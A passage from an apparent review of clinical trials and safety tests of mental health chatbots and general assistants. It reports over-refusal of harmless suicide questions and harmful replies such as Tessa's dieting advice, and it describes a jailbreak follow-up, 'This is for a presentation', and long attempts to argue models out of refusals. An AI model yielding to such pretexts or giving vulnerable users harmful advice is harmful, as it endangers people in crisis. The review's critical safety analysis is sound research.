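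Clinicians usually regard a fall of five points or more on the PHQ-9 as a meaningful improvement. If the changes in each group followed a normal distribution, about 57% of the Therabot group and 35% of the waitlist group would have improved by at least that much. On this rough estimate, Therabot produced a meaningful improvement in about 22 more people per hundred than the waitlist. That would be a valuable result for a treatment that takes six hours of a patient's time.

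The paper's effect sizes for the other conditions were similar at four weeks, at 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns. By eight weeks, the effect on weight concerns had fallen to 0.63.

### Where the "51% reduction" comes from

The trial's best-known figures come from Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, which reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression, 31% among people with anxiety and 19% among people at risk of eating disorders. Health news outlets repeated the figures, including Fierce Healthcare, whose article *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* also wrongly reported that no participant was taking medication.

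The 51% figure is the reduction within the Therabot group, before subtracting the waitlist group's improvement. If it refers to the eight-week fall of 7.93 points, the Therabot group must have started at about 15.5 points. A waitlist group that started at the same level and fell by 4.22 points would have had a 27% reduction without using Therabot. Therabot would then account for about 24 percentage points, less than half of the 51%.

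In the announcement, Jacobson also says the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". No group in the trial saw a therapist, so he is comparing the results with those of other studies of different patients, many of whom did not volunteer to be treated by an app. Heinz is more cautious, saying in the same announcement that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health and that the research team had to be able to step in immediately.

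### Kai, group therapy and the waiting list

A much larger trial tested Kai, an LLM-based chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. They ran the trial in 2025 and published it in JAMA Network Open in April 2026 as *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*.

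One trial compared the chatbot Kai with human-led group therapy, which seems like the hard test that the Therabot trial lacked. Students who used Kai had less anxiety afterwards than students who had group therapy, but the scores are less impressive than that result suggests. They come from a second report on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), which covers 977 students.

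| Group | Anxiety (GAD-7), start | Anxiety, 12 weeks | Depression (PHQ-9), start | Depression, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Anxiety rose by 1.18 points in group therapy and by 1.16 points on the waiting list. Since group therapy did no better than waiting, Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety is no stronger evidence than its advantage over the waiting list. Group therapy did help with depression, but Kai's lead over it was only 0.65 points, which did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Kai's clearest advantage over group therapy was in well-being, which improved a little with group therapy and more with Kai.

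The group format might explain the result for anxiety. One psychologist led each group of about 20 students for 90 minutes, which leaves four and a half minutes per student. Poor attendance doesn't explain the result, since students came to an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani, the lead researcher, suggested that the trial took place during a long period of stress in Israel, and a weekly meeting may not have been enough for students who needed help at other times. She doesn't claim that AI is better than therapy. A trial against individual therapy would be a much better test.

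The comparison with the waiting list is more useful. Kai's advantage was about two points on each questionnaire, or around 0.4 standard deviations. The students began with mild symptoms on average, so they had less room to improve than Therabot's users. A little over half of the gap in anxiety came from the waitlist group getting worse and the rest from Kai's users getting better, but preventing a decline is also a benefit.

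Among students who began with high anxiety scores (10 or more), 56.5% of Kai's users had dropped below 10 by the end, against 7.3% of the waitlist group. The waitlist figure is surprisingly low, because regression to the mean alone should probably have brought down more of that group. On the post-traumatic stress questionnaire, 54.3% of the waitlist group's high scorers dropped below the cut-off. Stress in Israel could have kept the students anxious, but it is hard to see why their trauma symptoms would then have improved. Nothing in either report resolves this discrepancy, which is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the trial.

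Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. To reduce bias, the researchers had an assistant with no connection to the company carry out the random assignment, and the analysts did not know which group was which. But the researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after they began collecting data, so the registration is weaker evidence that they chose their main outcomes before seeing any results.

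Kai's advantage over the waiting list persisted three months after the course ended, although about 35% of each group had dropped out by then, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events but brief increases in distress in four of Kai's 336 users and five of the 331 students in group therapy.

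These safety results also come from structured deployment. The researchers excluded students with psychosis, acute suicidality or a severe psychiatric condition, and anyone already in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that Kai's software flagged as risky and could contact the students involved. According to a university press release on EurekAlert!, a human support team was available around the clock.

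### Flourish

Some purpose-built chatbots, such as Sunnie in the Flourish app, aim to keep healthy people well instead of treating illness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the app to about half of 486 undergraduates at three American colleges for six weeks in autumn 2024 and put the rest on a waiting list. They asked students to use it at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout.

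By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive mood than students without it, with an effect size of 0.33. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues point out that they hadn't selected students for distress, so most had few symptoms to reduce.

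Even the positive results are fragile. The researchers tested eight main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance. A simple correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, would require a *p*-value below about 0.006, but the smallest *p*-value for a difference in the groups' trends over the six weeks was 0.020. Several small differences in the same direction are still mildly encouraging, but a friendly app with weekly self-care reminders might have produced them without any AI.

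Two of the researchers are employees and directors of Flourish Science, the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts of interest.

### Ash's pilot

Slingshot AI's study of Ash has no comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they started using the app. They have since extended the study to a year. Slingshot helped fund the research, and three of the five researchers are current or former employees. A fourth, Patricia Areán, who spoke to the FDA's advisers in 2025, holds advisor shares in the company. The fifth has received a research grant from it.

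After ten weeks, depression and anxiety had fallen, with effect sizes of 0.93 and 0.79 respectively. These measure change within a single group, so they are not directly comparable with Therabot's 0.58, which measures a difference between two groups. If Hull and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of starting scores, depression fell by about 4.6 points on the PHQ-9. People on Therabot's waiting list, whom Dartmouth also recruited through Meta advertisements, improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without using a chatbot.

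This shows how little we can conclude from the 0.93, but not that Ash is useless, since the two groups may have differed in ways that matter. Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a control group limits any claim about causes. They argue that their users improved more than control groups in other research typically do, but Therabot's waiting list shows how much control groups vary.

The inclusion criteria probably also inflated the results. Participants had to score at least 10 on one of the two questionnaires, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean. They also had to complete at least one follow-up, which excluded anyone who tried Ash once, disliked it and never came back. The researchers rejected 563 of the 1,808 user records they reviewed as possibly fraudulent, a concern for any study of this kind that recruits online.

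The researchers grouped Ash users by how their depression, anxiety, social support and daily activity changed together. They found that 57.2% fell into a "non-responding" group, 37.1% were improving and 5.7% were improving rapidly. An average across all users can hide the fact that most of them barely changed overall, even though time and regression to the mean would both tend to make Ash look effective.

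Five of the 217 people who answered the depression questionnaire at six weeks had got worse, but the 82 who didn't answer may have been doing less well than the rest. Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for possible crisis content, and clinicians agreed that it had directed all of these users to suitable help. They found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts beyond a certain level, psychosis or severe substance misuse, who would have been the hardest cases for the software.

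### Pooled results

Several teams have combined trials of mental health chatbots in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to larger or more precise trials. For depression, their averages are very close:

- 0.41 in Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, from three comparisons with waiting lists or other low-intensity controls among students.
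- 0.40 in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, from ten studies.
- 0.43 in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, from 17 comparisons among adolescents and young adults.
- 0.46 in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, from 11 trials with 2,220 participants.

An effect of 0.4 is about two points on the PHQ-9. The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it seems because some of them include the same trials. Effects also differed greatly between trials, which the averages don't show. In the review of 11 trials, the range for the average effect includes zero, and the effect in a new trial could plausibly range from a very large benefit to a moderate harm. Among adolescents and young adults, LLM-based chatbots analysed separately had no statistically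 significant effect on depression because their results varied so widely. Older chatbots, which follow rules or choose from stored replies, had more consistent results.

The results for anxiety are more confusing. Shao and colleagues found an effect of 0.44 from four comparisons, but the review of chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy found almost no effect (0.03) from eight studies with 1,161 participants. Two of Shao and colleagues' four trials were small pilots, so the Kai trial probably largely determines their average. If so, the evidence that chatbots reduce students' anxiety comes largely from one trial, which was led by a company's chief psychologist and in which the waitlist group got worse.

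Nearly all of these comparisons leave open whether the therapy in a chatbot matters, or only the novelty of having something that answers. The best test is to give the control group a different chatbot. Shao and colleagues found only two usable trials of this kind among students. Both compared MYLO, a scripted program that helps people think through a problem, with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. MYLO was no better than ELIZA for depression or anxiety. The trials were too small to rule out a substantial difference in either direction, and neither program resembles a modern chatbot. But the result shows why a purpose-built chatbot should have to outperform another chatbot, and comparisons with ChatGPT now offer a more relevant test.

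### Longer use, less supervision, new versions

Trials end long before many people would stop using a chatbot. Therabot's participants had four weeks of prompts and four more weeks of access, and Kai's course lasted 12 weeks. Ash's users had access for a year, but only 35% used it at all in the second half, and the typical user sent no messages in an average week. Their scores were as good at 12 months as at ten weeks, which could mean that Ash had a lasting effect or that people recovered naturally. The scores don't show what a year of regular use does, because most users had stopped using Ash.

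The evidence also gets weaker as conditions come closer to ordinary use. The Therabot and Kai trials had control groups, but staff or clinicians were watching for trouble. Ash's users found the app through advertisements and talked to it at home, much as its other customers did, but that study had no control group. Staff corrected 13 bad replies from Therabot, which would have stood if the same software had been used unsupervised. Perhaps most of these would have done no damage, but the trial couldn't test this because staff intervened.

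A trial result also may not hold for later versions of a chatbot. Flourish ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI has since superseded, so the same app with the same instructions could now behave differently. Unlike some companies, Woebot Health ran a separate trial when it wanted to add generative AI to its scripted chatbot. Campellone (2025) presents that trial as initial evidence that this can work with the right safeguards.

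Tessa was a chatbot that followed a fixed script to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, tested it in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk. It slightly reduced the women's concerns about weight and body shape, by about 0.2 standard deviations at three and six months. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, then offered Tessa to the public.

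In May 2023, as NEDA was preparing to close its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried its chatbot, Tessa, and published its advice to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. A dietitian might say the same to a patient with obesity, but saying it to someone recovering from an eating disorder comes close to telling them to relapse. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

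The script that Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had tested could not have produced this advice. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had since added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and NEDA said that nobody had consulted it about the change. The trial was still good evidence for the script, but not for the altered chatbot that people were now using. Areán advised the FDA's committee that a new therapeutic strategy needs a new trial, but applying that rule might not have caught the problem either, because Cass had upgraded the software to let Tessa answer more questions, not to offer a new kind of therapy.

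## Do purpose-built chatbots outperform general assistants?

Two randomised trials from 2026 compared a purpose-built chatbot with ChatGPT. In the smaller trial, both chatbots reduced depression by almost the same amount. In the larger one, the purpose-built chatbot did better by about two points on the PHQ-9. The evidence on safety is also mixed. A study led by Slingshot AI found that the company's app, Ash, gave fewer harmful replies to test prompts than OpenAI's models did. But in a simulation by university researchers, ChatGPT's patients did worse when it had instructions to act as a therapist.

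### ChatMind against ChatGPT

In the smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (April 2026), Barbora Kuta of Palacký University in the Czech Republic and colleagues compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app that offers solution-focused brief therapy. ChatMind asks what the problem is and what the user hopes for, then helps the user find a solution or a small step towards one. According to *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (Spichak, 2026), ChatMind ran on an OpenAI model, so the comparison mainly tested ChatMind's therapeutic instructions and the app around them.

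The researchers advertised for participants on Instagram, by email and in VOS, a wellness app with the same parent company as ChatMind. They accepted adult native English speakers who were not in psychiatric treatment, whether or not they had symptoms. Of the 147 people who completed the first questionnaire, 44 were in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in a control group that only answered questionnaires.

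The trial lasted three weeks. The ChatMind group was supposed to complete three sessions a week, each lasting roughly 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers asked the ChatGPT group to use ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, talking about whatever was bothering them for at least 10 minutes three times a week. Most of these conversations used the older GPT-4o model. In the table, positive numbers favour the first group named.

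| Comparison | Difference in PHQ-9 points | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind and control | 2.67 | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| ChatGPT and control | 2.47 | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |

Both chatbots fell short of the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the usual threshold for a benefit that matters to patients. Neither clearly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression that covers daily functioning. ChatMind's advantage over the control group is statistically fragile. Its *p*-value was 0.046 after correction for multiple tests, and this came from a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in ChatMind's favour. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the *p*-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

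Many participants dropped out, and the paper gives conflicting figures. According to the text, 92 of the 147 participants answered the final questionnaire, with similar shares in each group. The table of participants lists 76 dropouts, which would leave only 71. The paper's statistical test for unequal dropout matches the figures in the table. If those are right, ChatMind lost two-thirds of its group (29 of 44) and ChatGPT lost a little under half.

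ChatMind's users were also less likely to complete every session (17 of 44, compared with 38 of 60 in the ChatGPT group). Possible reasons are that ChatMind required a promotional code and that its fixed format may have become repetitive. Among people who completed the study as planned, those with ChatGPT improved slightly more on depression, though people who finish a course can differ from those who drop out.

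Unlike most people who use ChatGPT, the ChatGPT group had a stated purpose, a schedule, reminders twice a week and an end date. The researchers had also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The study therefore had many features of a structured deployment, although no clinician followed the conversations. Some of ChatGPT's benefit could have come from setting aside half an hour a week to think about a problem. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group with access to ChatGPT but no instructions.

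### What "no difference" means with 104 people

A trial can find no difference between two chatbots because they work equally well or because it had too few participants to detect one. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the standard error of the effect size (its typical chance error) is approximately

√(1/44 + 1/60) ≈ 0.20

The published 95% interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from a 2.2-point advantage for ChatGPT on the PHQ-9 to a 2.6-point advantage for ChatMind. Each chatbot beat the control group by about 2.5 points, so the difference between the chatbots could be roughly as large as the benefit of using either one.

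A trial meant to detect a true effect size *d* needs approximately this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a small effect of 0.2, just over one PHQ-9 point in Kuta and colleagues' trial, *n* is about 390. Their trial had only about a one in six chance of detecting an effect that small. If 37% of participants again did not answer the last questionnaire, researchers would need to recruit about 620 people per group.

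The researchers call their trial a pilot and based its size on an effect of 1.24, from a trial of the same therapy with human therapists. They needed only 16 people per group to detect an effect that large. The result rules out a very large advantage for ChatMind over ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. To show that, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they could ignore, then find that the confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within that limit in either direction. With a limit of 0.2, they would need about 525 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing this if the chatbots really were equal.

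### Nancy, a specially trained chatbot

The larger trial favoured the purpose-built chatbot. *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested Nancy, which runs on a language model specialised for psychological counselling. The trial randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety to Nancy, ChatGPT, an educational e-book or a waiting list for 28 days.

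Depression scores fell by 2.13 points more with Nancy than with ChatGPT (95% interval 0.59 to 3.66; effect size 0.44), and anxiety scores fell by 1.58 points more (effect size 0.35). Nancy also reduced depression by 2.95 points more than the waiting list did, so ChatGPT's advantage over the waiting list was only about 0.8 points. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT's advantage over the control group was about 2.5 points.

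Nancy beat the e-book by 5.81 points on depression, which means that people with the e-book did almost three points worse than people on the waiting list. An educational booklet seems unlikely to have caused that, and disappointment at missing out on a chatbot would presumably have affected the waiting list too. The four groups also didn't differ significantly in positive or negative emotions, which is surprising if depression fell so much more in one group than in another. These unexplained results are a reason to be cautious about Nancy's lead over ChatGPT as well.

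If Nancy's lead over ChatGPT is real, it probably isn't because Nancy was warmer. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally empathic, and a typical day's use involved about 17 exchanges with Nancy and 16 with ChatGPT. This fits an expert group's warning in *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* that people may mistake conversational skill for clinical benefit.

The two trials don't necessarily contradict each other. The difference between their results is small enough to be due to chance, and an average that gives more weight to the more precise trial would favour the purpose-built chatbots by about 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.9. But ChatMind and Nancy are different products, so the average doesn't describe either one. Extra training may help more than therapeutic instructions do. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a psychologist at Stanford, told Spichak that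 the ChatMind trial hadn't used "a specially designed foundation model". A trial could test this by comparing a general model, the same model with therapeutic instructions, and the same model with extra training.

Therabot's developer Nicholas Jacobson told Spichak that his team's internal data show it to be better than general models, but other researchers can't evaluate those data because they are unpublished. Jacobson said he won't test Therabot against general models because they can be "profoundly unsafe". A researcher who believes a treatment is dangerous shouldn't assign patients to it, and many of Therabot's participants were much more unwell than Kuta and colleagues' volunteers. But many people like Therabot's participants already use ChatGPT unsupervised, so a trial with screening and staff on call would probably be safer for them than what they do now. The psychiatrist John Torous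 thinks companies selling specialised chatbots will have to test them against public models to justify themselves.

### Scripted against generative Woebot

Trials can also compare two versions of a purpose-built chatbot to find out which design features matter. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues gave 81 adults a generative AI version of Woebot and 79 a scripted version for two weeks in autumn 2023. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health.

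Even in the generative version, which used an early OpenAI language model, software checked each user's message for signs of danger and changes of subject before it reached the model, and checked the model's reply before it reached the user. The model's instructions prohibited diagnosis and medical advice.

Satisfaction and users' bond with Woebot were similar in both groups. Users confirmed 98% of the time that the generative version had correctly understood their problem, compared with 69% for the scripted version. In the scripted group, 34% correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 66% in the generative group. If there were only two possible answers, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so the script seems to have passed for AI quite well.

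Staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no violations of the safety rules, but they noted four undesirable replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth told someone with a hangover that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories", which could be a bad reply for a person with a drinking problem.

Campellone and colleagues found no obvious harm in a two-week trial of Woebot, but the trial can't show whether users got better or how Woebot compared with a general assistant. They didn't design it to detect statistical differences, and they reported no results for depression or anxiety. They also excluded people who had suicidal plans or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

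### Harmful replies to test prompts

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received a research grant from the company.

One of their four tests used 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, taken from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The researchers sent each prompt to each model 100 times, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the replies were harmful. They then sent the follow-up "This is for a presentation", a common way to get around a refusal. The table shows the share of replies judged harmful.

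| Prompts | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Drugs | 9.9% | 31% | 54% | 45% |
| All 30 prompts | 6.2% | 20% | 52% | 43% |
| All 30, after the follow-up | 12.3% | 31% | 69% | 39% |

Ash did best in every row, but the size of its lead varies widely between comparisons. After the follow-up message, the share of its replies about self-harm and suicide that were harmful rose from 0.4% to 10%, close to GPT-5's 13%. The figures for GPT-5.2 are also doubtful because, unlike those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, they don't match the paper's own significance tests, which imply higher rates of harm.

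Ash's advantage is harder to interpret in a second test, which measured how often a model directly answered 30 questions about suicide from earlier research by McBain's team. Ash did so 11% of the time, and the OpenAI models between 54% and 68%. Stamatis and colleagues include these percentages in their summary of "enabling or harmful content", but some of the questions, such as how to help a friend who may be suicidal or how many Americans die by suicide each year, are harmless and deserve an answer.

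Clinicians rated nine of the questions as low or very low risk, and these nine account for just over half of Ash's lead over GPT-5. On the six most dangerous questions, Ash, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly. Ash's advantage was clearest on the five questions at the next-highest risk level, which include several about the lethality of different methods. Ash never answered these directly, while GPT-5 gave direct answers a third of the time and the two newer models more often.

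The models performed about equally well on the other two tests, one made up of plainly unsafe requests and the other of long attempts to talk a model out of its refusal. Every model gave safe replies at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-5.1 therefore looks almost perfectly safe on these two tests, even though it gave harmful replies half the time on another.

### Why test prompts may not predict real use

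A test measures how often a chatbot fails on the prompts that its writers chose. The failure rate in real use also depends on how often people say such things. Suppose chatbot A gives a harmful reply to 50% of direct requests for dangerous information but to only 1% of indirect signs of risk, while chatbot B fails on 5% of each. On a test made up of direct requests, A looks ten times worse than B. But if only one risky conversation in a hundred includes a direct request, A's failure rate is

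0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.5%

and B's is still 5%. A now looks much safer, though neither chatbot has changed.

Test conditions can also differ from ordinary use. Stamatis and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through a developer connection without any instructions, whereas ChatGPT includes whatever instructions and safeguards OpenAI has added. The researchers also tested Ash without its separate risk detector. Most of their tests used one or two messages, and Wiltsey Stirman warns that a chatbot's safeguards can "degrade over time" when someone talks to it for months. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a review of general-purpose models, recommends moving beyond written scenarios to study real patients.

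Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model screened each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's risk detector had already flagged 456 of these. Clinical psychologists read the rest and found a real risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm but no suicidal thoughts, and in one the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message.

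Three misses in 20,000 is a far lower rate than on the test prompts, but most of those conversations presumably contained no risk to miss. The psychologists read only flagged conversations, so they couldn't find a case that both the language model and the detector had missed. The researchers also made the audit less sensitive in its second half by requiring the language model to flag a conversation in three of its four readings, instead of one, before a psychologist saw it. All three misses came from the first half. The audit also didn't cover delusions, mania or harmful advice about eating, on which Ash had done worse in the tests.

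The real conversations do include cases that test writers can overlook. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of suicidal risk. When the user later used only the code, the risk detector did not flag it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources.

This is the best evidence so far on how Ash handles suicide risk in practice, but it doesn't show whether Ash is safer than ChatGPT, because the audit included no ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI could let outside researchers run the same audit on consenting users' conversations. The researchers would still have to account for differences between the two user groups, since people who choose a mental health app may express distress more openly than people who first used ChatGPT for help with homework.

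### Simulated patients

Researchers can test longer conversations without endangering anyone by having one language model play the patient and another the therapist. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) did this for alcohol use disorder in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*. They work at Northeastern University and Harvard Medical School, not for any of the companies whose chatbots they tested.

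Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played 15 fictional patients written for the study. It tracked ten aspects of each patient's state of mind, such as hopelessness and craving, and updated them after every message from the therapist. After each session, it wrote an account of the patient's next week, including any relapse, self-harm, family conflict or decision to quit. Each therapist gave 30 courses of up to four weekly sessions.

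Two of the therapists were the same GPT-5 model, one with almost no instructions and the other with detailed instructions in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons to change. The researchers gave the same instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personalities, and had the patients read an official American booklet on drinking.

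| Therapist | Bad outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini, therapy instructions | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, therapy instructions | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

ChatGPT's patients had two-thirds more bad outcomes when it had the therapy instructions than when it didn't. With the same instructions, Gemini's patients had 100 fewer bad outcomes than ChatGPT's, so the choice of model mattered too. ChatGPT checked for danger more often with the instructions than without them, and its patients had fewer suicides, but suicides were too rare for that difference to be strong evidence.

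Transcripts of the Character.AI sessions suggest how some patients got worse. One patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The chatbot accepted the metaphor and kept suggesting ways to feel along the walls, until the patient said there was no longer a "me" to do the feeling. The chatbot's replies were agreeable and meant to be helpful, so a test that checked single replies for harmful instructions would probably have missed the problem.

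The simulation's absolute numbers mean little. Four of the 30 simulated patients who read the booklet on drinking died by suicide within about a month, which is a wildly implausible rate. Gemini evidently gave the patients much more eventful lives than most real patients lead. Nine reviewers with knowledge of treating addiction rated a sample of the patients 3.77 out of 5 for realism, and some found the dialogue melodramatic. Gemini also generated every patient's side of the conversation, which may have helped the Gemini therapist. The researchers added up bad outcomes over the whole course of therapy, so a patient who stayed longer had more weeks in which something could go wrong.

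The simulation does show that therapeutic instructions don't necessarily make a general model safer. Steenstra and colleagues adapted the instructions from earlier work and expected them to help. A company that writes similar instructions for its own chatbot should check whether they help.

### Whether "specialised or general" is the wrong question

Nelson, Kalinich and Torous (2026) titled their article in the medical journal JAMA *Specialized or General-Purpose—The Wrong Question for Mental Health AI Safety*. The evidence gives that view considerable support. On the campaign group's prompts, the rate of harmful replies differed by 14 percentage points between Ash and GPT-5, but by 32 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, two general models from the same company. Knowing only that a chatbot was general-purpose would therefore have given little idea of how often its replies were harmful.

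Purpose-built chatbots vary too, as Nancy, ChatMind and Woebot show. To judge whether a chatbot is safe for its patients, a clinic needs results from testing the current version of that product with similar people. It also needs to know what happens after a patient says something alarming. A general assistant could pass a test of this kind that a specialised chatbot fails.

The Society for Digital Mental Health's *AI Mental Health Care* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls it "critical to distinguish" the two kinds of model. The best argument for doing so is that a general assistant has to serve people with conflicting needs. A nurse may need to know what dose of a medicine is dangerous, and a student may be writing an essay on suicide statistics. ChatGPT would fail both of them if it refused to answer. The maker of a therapy chatbot can mostly avoid this conflict. Ash, for example, can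 refuse far more questions without much harm to its users, who can look up statistics elsewhere. Makers of general assistants will still face the conflict however good their models become.

A narrow purpose also makes a chatbot easier to test. Researchers can list the main situations a chatbot for mild depression should handle and decide what a good reply to each would be, which nobody can do for everything people ask ChatGPT.

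These are good reasons to expect a well-made specialised chatbot to be safer, but they don't show that any particular product is. General assistants might also narrow the gap by becoming more cautious when a conversation turns personal, as OpenAI says it is trying to make ChatGPT do. For that to work, the assistant has to recognise the change, which is difficult when someone in crisis asks the same question as the nurse.

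## What happens when people confide in general assistants unsupervised

Researchers don't seem to have published the most direct test of unsupervised confiding, a trial that gives half of a group of distressed people free use of ChatGPT for several months and keeps the other half away from it. Existing experiments mostly involve ordinary volunteers and short conversations, and their average effects on loneliness are small. Evidence of serious harm comes from OpenAI's monitoring, chat logs and case reports. Some users clearly become delusional or suicidal while talking to a chatbot, but nobody knows how often the chatbot contributes.

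### Four weeks of assigned conversations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of conversation:

- **Personal**, with a daily prompt such as reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for.
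- **Non-personal**, with a daily prompt on a subject such as how historical events shaped technology.
- **Open-ended**, on anything the participant liked.

They also randomly assigned one of three interfaces: text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. The main results are below. "Emotional dependence" means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it. Negative numbers are better.

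| Comparison | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and open-ended conversation | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Neutral voice and text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice and text | −0.03 | −0.11 |

Personal conversations therefore left people lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on ChatGPT, though these differences are tiny. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so 0.03 points is an effect size of about 0.04. Even the largest difference in the table, 0.11 points of dependence, is an effect size of about 0.15.

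The loneliness result could also be due to chance. Fang and colleagues tested four outcomes against four assigned conditions, and a simple correction for 16 comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.003. The *p*-value for loneliness after personal conversations was 0.02. The results for voice and dependence easily meet the stricter threshold, but the researchers adjusted for how long people talked each day, and people with a voice interface talked for longer. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can distort the comparison, so the table doesn't show the overall effect of giving someone a voice interface.

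Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who talked for longer did worse, but they chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that longer use caused the difference.

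The trial also differs from ordinary confiding. The researchers chose the personal topics, and responding to a prompt about gratitude is very different from telling ChatGPT that your marriage is over. Participants averaged about five minutes a day. The trial is decent evidence that brief personal conversations don't make typical adults much lonelier or more dependent within a month, but we can learn little from it about people in crisis.

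### Happier than after journaling

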